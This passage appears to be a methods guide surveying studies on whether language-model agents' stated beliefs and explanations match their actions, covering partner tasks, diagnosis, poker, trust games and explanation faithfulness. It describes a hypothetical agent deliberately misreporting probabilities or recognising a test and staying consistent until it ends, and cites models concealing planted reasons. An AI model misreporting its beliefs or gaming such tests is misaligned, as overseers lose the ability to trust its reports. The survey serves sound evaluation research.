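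1. Calculates the similarity between the guide and the follower in each run at the same stage of the task, say after 30 steps.
2. Pairs each guide with followers from the other runs at that stage. With 20 runs, this gives 380 mismatched pairs.
3. Subtracts the average for the mismatched pairs from the average for the real ones.

If real teammates have an average similarity of 0.80 and mismatched agents average 0.77, only 0.03 of the similarity can be attributed to being on the same team. The experimenter can test whether chance could explain this gap by reassigning the partners at random a thousand times and counting how often the shuffled teams average 0.80 or more.

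The comparison should match agents by role, because guides and followers do different jobs, and by stage of the task. Agents near the end of a route will write about finishing, so comparing them with agents near the start would make real teammates look more alike than they are.

The baseline doesn't detect shared mistakes. If the follower misreads a message and convinces the guide that the line is in the right place, their answers will be more alike than those of strangers, so the experimenter still has to check both answers against the log.

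### Three yardsticks for reports about the partner

The experimenter can compare an agent's report of what its partner is trying to do with the partner's next action, stated intentions, or behavior over many turns.

The next action is the easiest to check because the program records it. *ANTE* (2026) uses the same idea for coding agents, which forecast whether a test will pass and whether a command will run cleanly. It checks these forecasts against the next observation. With a partner, the experimenter also has to decide whether an action already under way counts. This choice made a large difference in Szlatincsán and colleagues' household tasks.

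However, predicting the next action may not require insight into the partner. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, six models predicted what type of action a person would take next. All six were right every time about guides, because guides could only send messages. For followers, who could also draw, erase, undo or start again, accuracy was between 44% and 59%. Yet the models were much worse at predicting how guides described their own thinking than how followers described theirs.

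To check an agent's report of its partner's intent, the experimenter asks a copy of the partner, at the same moment, what it intends. This is the most direct comparison, but it checks one report against another. The partner may describe its aims badly or, in a competitive game, keep up the story it has told the other players. If both agents use the same model, their answers may also agree because of stock phrasing.

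Long-run behaviour is harder to fake. If the guide keeps steering the line back to the east over the next ten turns, its goal is probably to get the line there. But the guide's goal may also change during those turns, or the guide may be reacting to what the follower has done since.

The three can disagree even about a simple report:

| Situation | Report about the partner | Next action | Stated intent | Long-run behaviour |
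|---|---|---|---|---|
| A DayTrader partner pays into the pot for a few rounds to win trust, then stops | "It wants to keep its money for itself" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The guide wants the line east of the wall but types "west" by mistake, then corrects itself | "It wants the line to go west" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A DayTrader partner means to keep contributing, but gives up when others don't | "It wants to contribute" | Right | Right | Wrong |

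In the last case, the report was right at the time, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong because of what happened later. In the first, an experimenter who checked only the next action would penalise the agent for seeing through its partner. It's therefore better to publish the three scores separately than to average them. If an experimenter needs a single score for intent, the natural choice is to score the report against the partner's stated intent, unless the partner later acts against it for no visible reason.

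These difficulties mostly disappear when a program plays the partner, because the experimenter knows the rule it follows. The visitor and the unseen helper in Li and colleagues' tasks were programs of this kind. After the first relevant evidence, the robot's top answer was right 31.3% of the time for the visitor and 28.7% for the helper. The evidence about the visitor comes from only 11 episodes, but it doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own intentions. However, a scripted partner may be simpler than a real one.

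The yardsticks can also disagree because the agent has no single, consistent view of its partner. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested this with GPT-4o. In the main scenario, a man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told the model what he liked and what he believed was in each container, and asked where he would go. They also told the model where he went and asked what he wanted or believed.

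If the model used one consistent picture of how people choose, its answers to the first kind of question would determine its answers to the second. For example, if it predicts that someone who dislikes apples will walk to the basket, it should rate a dislike of apples as more likely after seeing him walk there. Muchovej and colleagues calculated these implied answers with Bayes' rule and compared them with the model's direct answers. The two weren't positively correlated. In an equivalent scenario about choosing a film, the correlation was 0.57 for what the person wanted but 0.03 for what he believed.

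That result came from one older model, and current models may be more consistent. It is still a good reason to test predictions and inferred aims separately, since an agent may be good at one and poor at the other.

### Comparing models with people's own annotations

*Humans' ALMANAC* is the most detailed attempt so far to record what people think during a task like this. In 13 of its 25 pairs, the guide could watch the follower draw. Sessions had no time limit and averaged about 28 minutes.

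Chen and colleagues collected people's thoughts in two stages. When a pair had drawn about 25%, 50% and 75% of the route, the program stopped the participants and asked each to describe aloud the team's goal, the partner's intention and their own reasoning. This took 10 to 20 seconds. After the session, participants went back through their own actions. For each action, they saw a screenshot and their closest earlier answer, explained aloud what they had been doing, and chose labels for the team's goal, the partner's intention and their own reasoning. They also said whether they and their partner had a shared understanding.

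Chen and colleagues then asked six models to predict the labels. The models received a profile of the person, the map, the action, everything that had happened so far and the person's own earlier labels. The table gives the accuracy of Claude 4.6 Sonnet on the six test sessions. It also shows how common the most frequent label was, which is roughly what a model would score by giving that label every time:

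| | Team goal | Partner intent | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guide could watch** | | | |
| Most frequent label | 57% | 71% | 47% |
| Claude on followers | 75% | 76% | 56% |
| Claude on guides | 48% | 51% | 27% |
| **Guide could not watch** | | | |
| Most frequent label | 57% | 60% | 36% |
| Claude on followers | 68% | 71% | 55% |
| Claude on guides | 45% | 45% | 30% |

People's own reasoning was the hardest to predict for all six models, in both roles and both conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the team's goal and the partner's intent show up in the conversation, while private reasons often don't.

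However, own reasoning looks hardest partly because people's labels for it varied more. When the guide could watch, Claude's 76% for partner intent was only 5 points above the baseline of always choosing the most frequent label, while its 56% for own reasoning was 9 points above. When the guide couldn't watch, Claude's largest gain over the baseline was for own reasoning, at 19 points. For guides, Claude did worse than the baseline on everything.

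These baselines are approximate, because the published label frequencies combine guides and followers and each condition had only three test sessions. Repeating the person's previous label would be a tougher baseline. The models had access to that label, and someone carrying out an agreed plan will often still be doing so one action later.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on the other 19 sessions, which greatly improved its predictions for followers. For followers whose guide couldn't watch, it reached 88% for team goal, 84% for partner intent and 70% for own reasoning. It was no better than the larger models at predicting guides. The improvement with followers suggests that some of the larger models' errors came from not knowing how people use the labels, rather than from misunderstanding the situation.

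The labels are themselves self-reports that people gave from memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered their thoughts or made up reasons afterwards. What people said during the task resembled their own later explanations more than other people's, but some resemblance was inevitable because they could see their earlier answers on the screen while explaining them.

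Another limitation is that a partner label such as "understood and aligned" records one participant's impression of the other, which may be mistaken. A model that predicts the label correctly has matched the follower's impression of the guide, but not necessarily what the guide intended. Both partners annotated the same session, so researchers could check each impression against what the other partner reported at about the same time.

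### Traces from people who saw the video

Another way to judge a report about someone's beliefs is to compare it with the judgement of observers who know more. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) uses recordings of human teams to do this. In each team, a searcher walked through a building looking for boxes while a director guided them by voice from a map with deliberate mistakes.

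The researchers used six conversations with 1,142 utterances in total. After each utterance, three language models used only the transcript to record what the searcher and the director now believed, what each thought the other believed, and what their goals and commitments were. Two people did the same without video, and another pair did it with video of what the searcher saw and where they were. The second pair's records served as the standard.

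A language model then compared the other traces with the standard and sorted the discrepancies into four types. An omission is a belief missing from the trace, and an unsupported belief is one that the standard neither confirms nor rules out. The other two types, contradictions and false beliefs, both involve conflicting claims. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Who wrote the trace | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
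|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |

The clearest difference is that people had about half as many unsupported beliefs as the best model. In one example, the director asks about a cubicle and a door, and o3-mini adds that the director's goal is to confirm features of the environment. This is plausible, but it isn't in the standard.

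The totals are less informative than they look. A trace with more entries has more chances to be wrong, which may explain some of Claude's total. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also point out that some differences arise because the video shows things nobody mentioned, which a reader of the transcript couldn't have known, but their counts don't separate these from mistakes in reasoning. They also define a contradiction inconsistently. In the main text, it means that the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs, which could easily happen when the director's map is wrong, while the judge's instructions use it to mean that two annotators disagree.

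The bigger problem is the judge. Each model judged its own traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, they found that many of the reported discrepancies weren't real:

| Who wrote the trace | Discrepancies reported | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |
| Gemma | 186 | 147 (79%) |
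| People without video | 187 | 98 (52%) |

Before the check, people appear to do about as well as o3-mini and Gemma on this conversation, but afterwards they have about a third fewer discrepancies than either. The corrected counts still leave out anything the judges missed, and a lenient judge would make its own traces look better. An experimenter who uses a model to mark agents' reports should therefore use the same judge for all of them, hide which agent wrote each one, and check by hand a sample that includes reports in which the judge found nothing wrong.

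## Testing whether a reported belief guides the agent's actions

Checking an agent's reports against the log can't show whether it acts on the beliefs it reports. A follower gets full marks if it reports the correct side of the wall and then ignores it when drawing, but no marks if it reports the wrong side by mistake and draws accordingly, even though the second report explains its behaviour better.

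*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three cases in which an agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction anyway. The agent, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a grid with walls and a locked door. The three cases were chosen as examples, so they can't show how common this is. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask which action it currently preferred and what it believed about six features of the current state. The preferred action changed 682 times, but any of the six answers became right or wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good action to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. The questions covered only the current state, though, so some of these switches may have come from mistakes in planning the route.

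A good action is also weak evidence of a correct belief. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or defect. When the opponent played at random, the model identified it correctly only 26% of the time, yet its probability of making the best move was 0.87. Defecting is the best reply to random play, and it is also the safe choice for a player that doesn't know its opponent's strategy. The belief mattered much more against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. Cooperating worked best there, and the model learned to cooperate mainly in games where it had identified the opponent. So a test of whether beliefs guide actions needs situations where different beliefs call for different actions.

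### Two tests

Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't require the experimenter to know what the agent wants. This is useful because a cautious follower might erase its line at a 10% chance of error and a bold one only at 60%, even if both act on the beliefs they report.

Let *θ* be 1 if a statement about the situation is true and 0 if it is false, such as the statement that the follower's line is on the correct side of the wall. Let *p* be the probability the agent reports that the statement is true, and *a* the action it chooses. The experimenter collects all three for many situations, asking for the probability and the action in separate contexts so that neither answer influences the other.

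The first test is whether the report contains everything the agent knows about *θ* that affects its choice. Among situations with the same report, the action should carry no further information about the truth:

Pr(*θ* = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(*θ* = 1 | *p*)

We assume that an agent chooses by weighing how good each action would be if the fact were true and if it were false, using its belief as the weights. Its choice may also be partly random, but the randomness is unrelated to whether the fact is true. So among cases where the agent has the same belief, its action can't help predict whether the fact is true. If the action does help among cases with the same reported belief, the agent was using information that it left out of its report.

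The second test is whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions this is simple: the more confident the follower is in its line, the more often it should draw on rather than erase. With three, an action in the middle can become more common and then less common. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a score *d*, which stands for how much more the action is worth when the fact is true than when it is false. If *q*(*p*) is the share of choices that go to an action at report *p*, then for any lower report *p* and higher report *p*′,

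Σ *q*(*p*) *d* ≤ Σ *q*(*p*′) *d*

where the sums run over all the actions. Nobody knows the agent's real scores, so a program searches for scores between 0 and 1 that fit the data best. It sorts the reports into groups from low to high and makes the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as it can. The size of that smallest rise, written *γ*, is the result of the test.

Suppose the follower chooses like this:

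| Reported chance that the line is right | Erases | Asks the guide | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The best scores are 0 for erasing, 2/3 for asking and 1 for drawing on. They give the three rows average scores of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.93, so *γ* is 0.40. The follower passes even though asking becomes more common and then less common. A negative *γ* would mean that no set of scores makes the choices move consistently in one direction. A *γ* of zero is a weak pass, which even an agent that ignored its own reports could get.

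### A hundred reports of 0.6

Suppose an agent reports a probability of 0.6 in 100 cases:

| What the agent does | Cases | Fact is true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Holds back | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All cases | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The agent's report of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 cases are true. But someone who also saw the agent's actions could make better predictions: 0.8 when it acts and 0.4 when it holds back. If 0.6 reflected everything the agent knew, about 30 cases in each group would be true, and chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as 40 true cases in one group and 20 in the other.

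We can measure the size of the failure by comparing prediction errors. Predicting 0.6 every time gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second gives errors of 0.16 and 0.24, or 0.20 on average. Knowing the action therefore reduces the error by about 17%.

One explanation is that the agent believed 0.8 in some cases and 0.4 in others, but said 0.6 in all of them. Another is noise. If copies of an agent that believes 0.7 would answer anything from 0.6 to 0.8, a single answer measures the belief imprecisely. The action is a second measurement of the same belief, so it adds information even though the agent has hidden nothing. Averaging several reports for each situation reduces this noise.

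### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues' four medical datasets covered structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The first two used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. The language models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

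In one context, each model gave the probability of the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers turned these answers into three actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling it out, or deferring.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, in the sense that a statistical measure of the remaining link between action and truth was clearly above zero. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers trained one program to predict the truth from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the action. The table gives the percentage by which knowing the action reduced the error on new cases:

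| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 |

The improvement was statistically significant in only eight of the 16 combinations. The reports were least complete for heart disease and for Llama. For the other models on fever and diabetes, the reports left out almost nothing.

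The prediction figures are probably more reliable than the other measure. Each patient appears five times with the same true diagnosis and often the same action, which can make the link between diagnosis and action look stronger than it is. The researchers kept all five repeats of a patient together when they split the data for the prediction programs, but they don't describe doing this for the other measure.

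Correcting the reports for over- or underconfidence didn't help. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the measured link between action and truth was stronger after the correction. Such a correction can't solve the problem, as the 100-case example shows, because it would leave every 0.6 at 0.6 and the agent would still treat two kinds of case differently.

The agents did better on the second test. Nine combinations met the bar for clear monotonicity, three of them narrowly. Six were consistent with weak monotonicity, and one, Llama on fever, violated it by a small amount (*γ* = −0.011). Llama on crying infants had the highest *γ*, at 0.266, but also the strongest remaining link between action and truth. An agent can therefore follow its reported probability closely by this measure and still act on information that the report omits.

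Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. If a doctor doesn't know whether a patient smokes, the probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to smoke. The models, including those that did well on the tests comparing probabilities with actions, usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did. An agent's beliefs can evidently guide its decisions even when they violate the laws of probability.

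### One belief behind many answers

In a follow-up study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) address the problem of noise by treating the belief as a hidden number that no single answer reveals exactly. For each of 500 cases, they asked each model 16 different questions, including requests for a probability, multiple-choice ratings, decisions and bets. They did this for kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf and predictions about social science experiments.

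For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that the hidden belief *z* determines the chance of a "yes" as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) is ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), *α* sets how high the belief must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and *β* sets how sharply the choice changes around that point. They estimate *z* from some of a model's answers and then try to predict the others.

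For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict. Stated probabilities measured the hidden belief fairly well, especially in capable models. This suggests that part of what Yamin and colleagues found was older or weaker models reporting their beliefs imprecisely, rather than holding beliefs that had nothing to do with their actions.

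Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change substantially while it reasons about a case. An experimenter who copies the agent before it reasons may therefore record a different belief from the one the agent acts on.

### Why a pass doesn't rule out misreporting

Suppose the follower deliberately halves every probability, reporting 0.4 when it believes 0.8 and 0.2 when it believes 0.4. The reports still separate the two kinds of case, so the action adds no information. Higher reports also go with more drawing and less erasing, so the follower passes both tests while misreporting every time.

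If the follower's real beliefs are accurate, the claims it makes with 0.4 confidence would come true about 80% of the time in the log. But an honest, underconfident follower would produce the same data. An agent that recognised the test could also keep its reports and actions consistent until the test ended.

Yamin and colleagues proved that this limit is inherent in the method. If an agent passes both tests, there is some nearly rational decision-maker that sincerely holds the reported beliefs and would produce the same reports and actions. Without assumptions about what the agent wants, the data can't distinguish the agent from that decision-maker. The researchers describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to confirming it.

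### Using the tests in a game

Each patient in the diagnosis tasks was a separate case, with a condition that the model's decision couldn't change. Games need more care.

The experimenter must first choose a fact that the next action can't affect. "Will we reproduce the route?" is a poor question because the next stroke helps determine the answer, so the action would predict the truth even if the report were perfect. "Is the end of your line on the correct side of the wall now?" avoids this problem. The fact must also matter to the agent's choice of action. DayTrader's confidence scores, which didn't fall while cooperation collapsed, don't suit this test because they aren't probabilities of any definite fact that determines whether investing in the pot pays.

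The value of an action also changes during a game. A follower with two steps left won't use one to erase a line, even if it is sure the line is wrong. If lines are also wrong more often near the end, the follower's choice about erasing will appear to carry information about whether the line is wrong when it really reflects the shortage of steps. The experimenter can limit comparisons to moments with similar numbers of steps left, or give both prediction programs the number of steps left.

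At each moment, the experimenter asks some forked copies of the agent the belief question and asks others for their next action, without carrying it out. Using several copies of each kind shows how often the agent would erase, ask or draw from the same position. When testing the predictions, the experimenter has to keep all moments from a session together because they aren't independent.

The tests need a lot of data. In the 100-case example, the shares of true cases were 80% and 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 65% versus 55%, an experimenter would need about 370 independent cases in each group.

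Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf task is a useful template. The model read a game transcript from a villager's point of view, then said whether it would vote to eliminate a particular player if this were the last round. Each player's role was fixed from the start, so the vote couldn't change it, and specifying the last round removed any reason to wait. But the model was reading a game that others had played, and we don't yet know whether an agent in the middle of its own game would answer as coherently.

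### Changing what poker agents have written about their opponents

The tests so far measure the statistical link between belief and action. In TriEx, Wang and colleagues also tried to change an agent's belief and see whether its action changed too. Their agents played Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and up to five shared cards appear in three stages. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, played one another and five simple programs with fixed styles.

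Each agent's profile of an opponent had scores from 0 to 1 for five traits, such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. The researchers took decisions from the log, changed one trait score by a large amount (a score of 0.5 became 0.92 or 0.08) and had the agent decide again with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On average, 26% of actions changed when they altered aggressiveness and 27% when they altered risk tolerance. The researchers report that 89% of the results for aggressiveness and 88% for risk tolerance were consistent with the expected direction.

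These figures look like strong evidence that the profiles guide play, until one compares them with what happened when the agents decided again with the *same* profile. For aggressiveness, averaging the upward and downward changes, the percentages of actions that differed from the original were:

| Model | Profile altered | Profile unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15.3 | 15.4 |
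| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.8 | 22.6 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 27.3 |

Most of the changes therefore seem to be ordinary variation between repeated decisions. Only Llama shows a difference of more than about one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are similar, but argue that the direction of the changes shows a real effect. But the direction figures are hard to interpret. Models whose actions changed least tend to have the highest consistency, which suggests that unchanged actions count as consistent. If so, consistency would be about 87% even if the changed actions went in random directions. The action totals don't show a clear pattern either. Qwen raised its bets about 4 percentage points more often whether the researchers made an opponent look more aggressive or less aggressive.

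A better comparison would give each version of the profile to many copies of the agent facing the same decision, and measure how often the copies fold, call or raise with each version. The agents read their profiles before each decision and are instructed to use them, so a clear difference would show that written beliefs can steer play, but not that an agent without a written profile has any such belief about its opponents.

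TriEx also tested whether the agents' stated reasons fitted the cards and their bets. For each of 2,427 decisions, a judge model read the agent's explanation, the state of the game and the action, and said whether the explanation was probably a rationalisation. A program applied fixed rules to the same decisions:

| Stage | Judge suspects rationalisation | Rules suspect rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
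| Before any shared cards | 31% | 15% |
| After the first three | 61% | 27% |
| After the fourth | 64% | 33% |
| After the fifth | 65% | 39% |

The agents' stated reasons were mostly consistent with the game before the shared cards appeared and much less so afterwards. But neither column measures what caused the action. The agents wrote their explanations before committing to a move, so "rationalisation" here mostly means a mismatch with the cards, the odds or the size of the bet. The rules also flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which became more common once shared cards appeared, and this accounts for part of the increase in the last column.

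All six judge models were right at least 94% of the time when asked whether an agent had over- or underestimated an opponent's trait relative to the other players. They only had to compare two rankings, though, because they were given both the agent's scores and the opponents' actual statistics. Their numerical scores for how well a profile matched the opponent's behaviour were much less reliable, with rank correlations against the measured match ranging from 0.12 to 0.72. When scoring explanations, the judges tended to rank decisions similarly even when some gave higher scores than others. These results still give experimenters a reason to ask judges which of two reports fits better rather than to trust a score out of five.

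### Role-players and their stated beliefs

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that could read their own stated beliefs with agents that couldn't. The agents played the trust game, in which the first player decides how much of $10 to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to send back. Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 played the first player in the roles of 50 invented people.

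Beforehand, the researchers asked each model how characteristics such as age, education and openness affect people's behaviour. They then compared the predicted order of the groups with the order of the amounts the role-players actually sent. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse. The median correlations across nine characteristics were:

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
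|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game first didn't reliably improve how well the beliefs predicted behaviour. Results also varied widely around the medians. The larger Llama model's predictions about education ran in roughly the opposite order to its play under all three methods. Some characteristics, such as citizenship, have only two groups, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1.

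The models got the order right, but they greatly exaggerated the effect of personality when they predicted dollar amounts. For all three models, the predicted share of the variation in transfers explained by openness differed from the share in actual play by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then added the stated beliefs to the role-playing prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. When they gave the models slightly altered versions of these beliefs, the correlation between the supplied beliefs and the models' play was 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. So even stating a belief in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar partial benefit in games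 where models favoured whichever move was labelled "A". Stating the model's belief about its opponent, as decoded from its activations, made it more willing to choose "B" when that was the best reply.

Mannekote and colleagues also had the models predict their own transfers over six rounds with a partner that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 each round, or everything it had if that was less. The predictions mostly became less accurate for later rounds, even though the partner followed a fixed rule that was available to the models. The exception was the smaller Llama, whose errors stayed level or fell slightly with the $3 and $5 partners.

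All three models are small or old by current standards, and the beliefs in the first part are about groups of people rather than the state of a game. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models would be more consistent. But assigning the agent a character adds a complication that the diagnosis tasks don't have. The agent's answer may express what the model expects of such a person, while its action depends on how well it stays in character.

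## Asking agents about their own reasoning

In the Map Task, the log shows where the follower's line ends, and a copy of the guide can report what the guide intended. But a researcher testing the follower's explanation of why it stopped at the wall has no outside record of the reason to compare it with.

Three kinds of text can pass for an agent's reasoning:

- Reasoning written before the action. Many models write out their thinking before they act, and a line such as "the guide mentioned the wall, so I'll stop there" can influence the stroke that follows.
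- An explanation given afterwards. The follower may use the same words when the experimenter asks why it stopped, but by then they can't have influenced the stroke.
- A prediction about itself, such as "if the guide hadn't mentioned the wall, I would have kept going". The experimenter can test this by giving copies of the follower a message without the wall.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Its written reasoning may influence its action but leave out something else that also affected the action, and its prediction of what it will do may be correct only because most agents would have done the same.

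### What the agent can look back on

When the experimenter later asks for a reason, the follower can consult only its context. If what the follower wrote before the stroke is still there, it can reread that. Otherwise it has to infer a reason from the messages and the stroke, as any other reader could. It may have an advantage over other readers, because a model that rereads the same text recomputes much the same internal activations, and its answer could draw on them. Experiments on introspection test whether models do this.

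Whether earlier reasoning stays in the context depends on the model and the harness. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which each step's input and output carry over to the next while the reasoning is discarded. But when the agent calls a tool, the developer needs to pass the reasoning back, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly tells developers to keep the reasoning across tool calls until the model issues a final message.

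An older version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the company's software automatically strips earlier reasoning. Under the newer rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some Claude models can use earlier reasoning if the developer sends it back. Each block of reasoning is tied to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it, and on affected accounts Anthropic returns an error if the developer has changed any of these. The developer can drop the block to avoid the error, but then the model doesn't see that reasoning.

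This rule shouldn't affect a forked copy that only gets a question at the end, but if an experimenter edits a message from ten turns ago, the copy may lose all the reasoning written after that message. The edited copies would then differ from the originals in both the edited message and the missing reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter can drop the same reasoning blocks from the unedited copies.

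It's worth recording whether the agent could still read its earlier reasoning when it gave each answer. The experimenter can also ask two copies of the agent the same question, one with the reasoning and one without. If only the first copy gives the original reason, it was probably rereading the earlier reasoning. If both give it, the reason may be obvious from the rest of the transcript.

### Changing the supposed reason

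Suppose the follower says it stopped because the guide's message mentioned the wall. The most direct test is to take the wall out of the message:

1. Save the context from just before the stroke, let 20 copies choose a stroke, and then ask each one for its reason.
2. Remove the mention of the wall and leave the rest of the message alone.
3. Let 20 fresh copies choose a stroke from the edited context, and ask them for their reasons too.
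4. Repeat the test with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different greeting.

| Do fewer copies stop at the wall? | Do they still say the message mentioned it? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The reason fits what drove the stroke |
| Yes | Yes | The message mattered, but the explanation is a stock phrase |
| No | No | The explanation follows the message, but the stroke doesn't depend on it |
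| No | Yes | Neither the stroke nor the explanation depends on the message |

If 18 of 20 copies stop with the original message and 6 of 20 with the edited one, the mention of the wall clearly mattered. If 17 of 20 still stop with the edited message, the mention probably wasn't necessary, but the stated reason could still be partly true, because the wall also appears on the follower's map and either cue might be enough on its own. To find out, the experimenter has to remove each cue separately and then both together.

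In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning themselves, so they knew what had changed its answer. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Albert Einstein. The added sentence told the model to leave Einstein out, giving either a plausible excuse, that pseudoscientists had misused his name, or an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

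Each model answered each request 100 times per condition. Afterwards, the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The table gives the percentage of answers that still included the expected item, and the percentage of later explanations that disclosed the planted reason:

| Model | Item kept, plausible excuse | Disclosed | Item kept, extreme excuse | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
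| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1 | 70.9 | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9 | 14.2 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without planted text, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time. So what a model writes before answering can strongly affect the answer. The explanations were much less informative. Models often gave respectable reasons unrelated to the planted one, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

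Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. A disclosure counted only if the model both repeated the planted reason and presented it as its own. The researchers also asked the question after every answer, even when the model had kept Einstein and the question made no sense. DeepSeek-R1 left out the item in 56.4% of the plausible cases. If all its disclosures came from those cases, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of them. The same correction raises its rate for the extreme excuse only to about 7%.

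It also matters whether the planted text was still in the context when the model was questioned. One model that disclosed the extreme excuse described the contents of its private reasoning, so it could evidently still see that text. A model that couldn't see it could not have reported the excuse, and its explanation would be a guess rather than concealment. Because the excuse was planted, these results also don't show how often a model would disclose a reason of its own.

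Most earlier studies tested the opposite case, where something influences the answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Hao and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which biased prompts changed models' answers while the written reasoning never mentioned the bias. Tests like this only work if the misleading cue changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models.

### Using the explanation to predict the next choice

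If the follower's reason is true, knowing it should help someone predict what the follower will do in a slightly different situation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed an early test of this kind, in which people read a model's explanation and inferred its answers to altered questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses people and models as judges, who predict the answers first without the explanation and then with it. They are told to predict what the model will answer rather than what they think is correct, because a judge who solves the problem can often predict a good model's answer without learning anything about its reasons.

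Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large version of this test with 18 models. Each model made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit, and explained them. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a second, real case that differed from the first in at most two features. The study used 7,000 of these pairs of cases, from seven datasets.

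The score compares the improvement in accuracy with the largest improvement possible:

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Here *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is their accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. The models' average gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation could help without drawing on any special knowledge, though, since a thoughtful outsider might have given the same one. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

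| Model family | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
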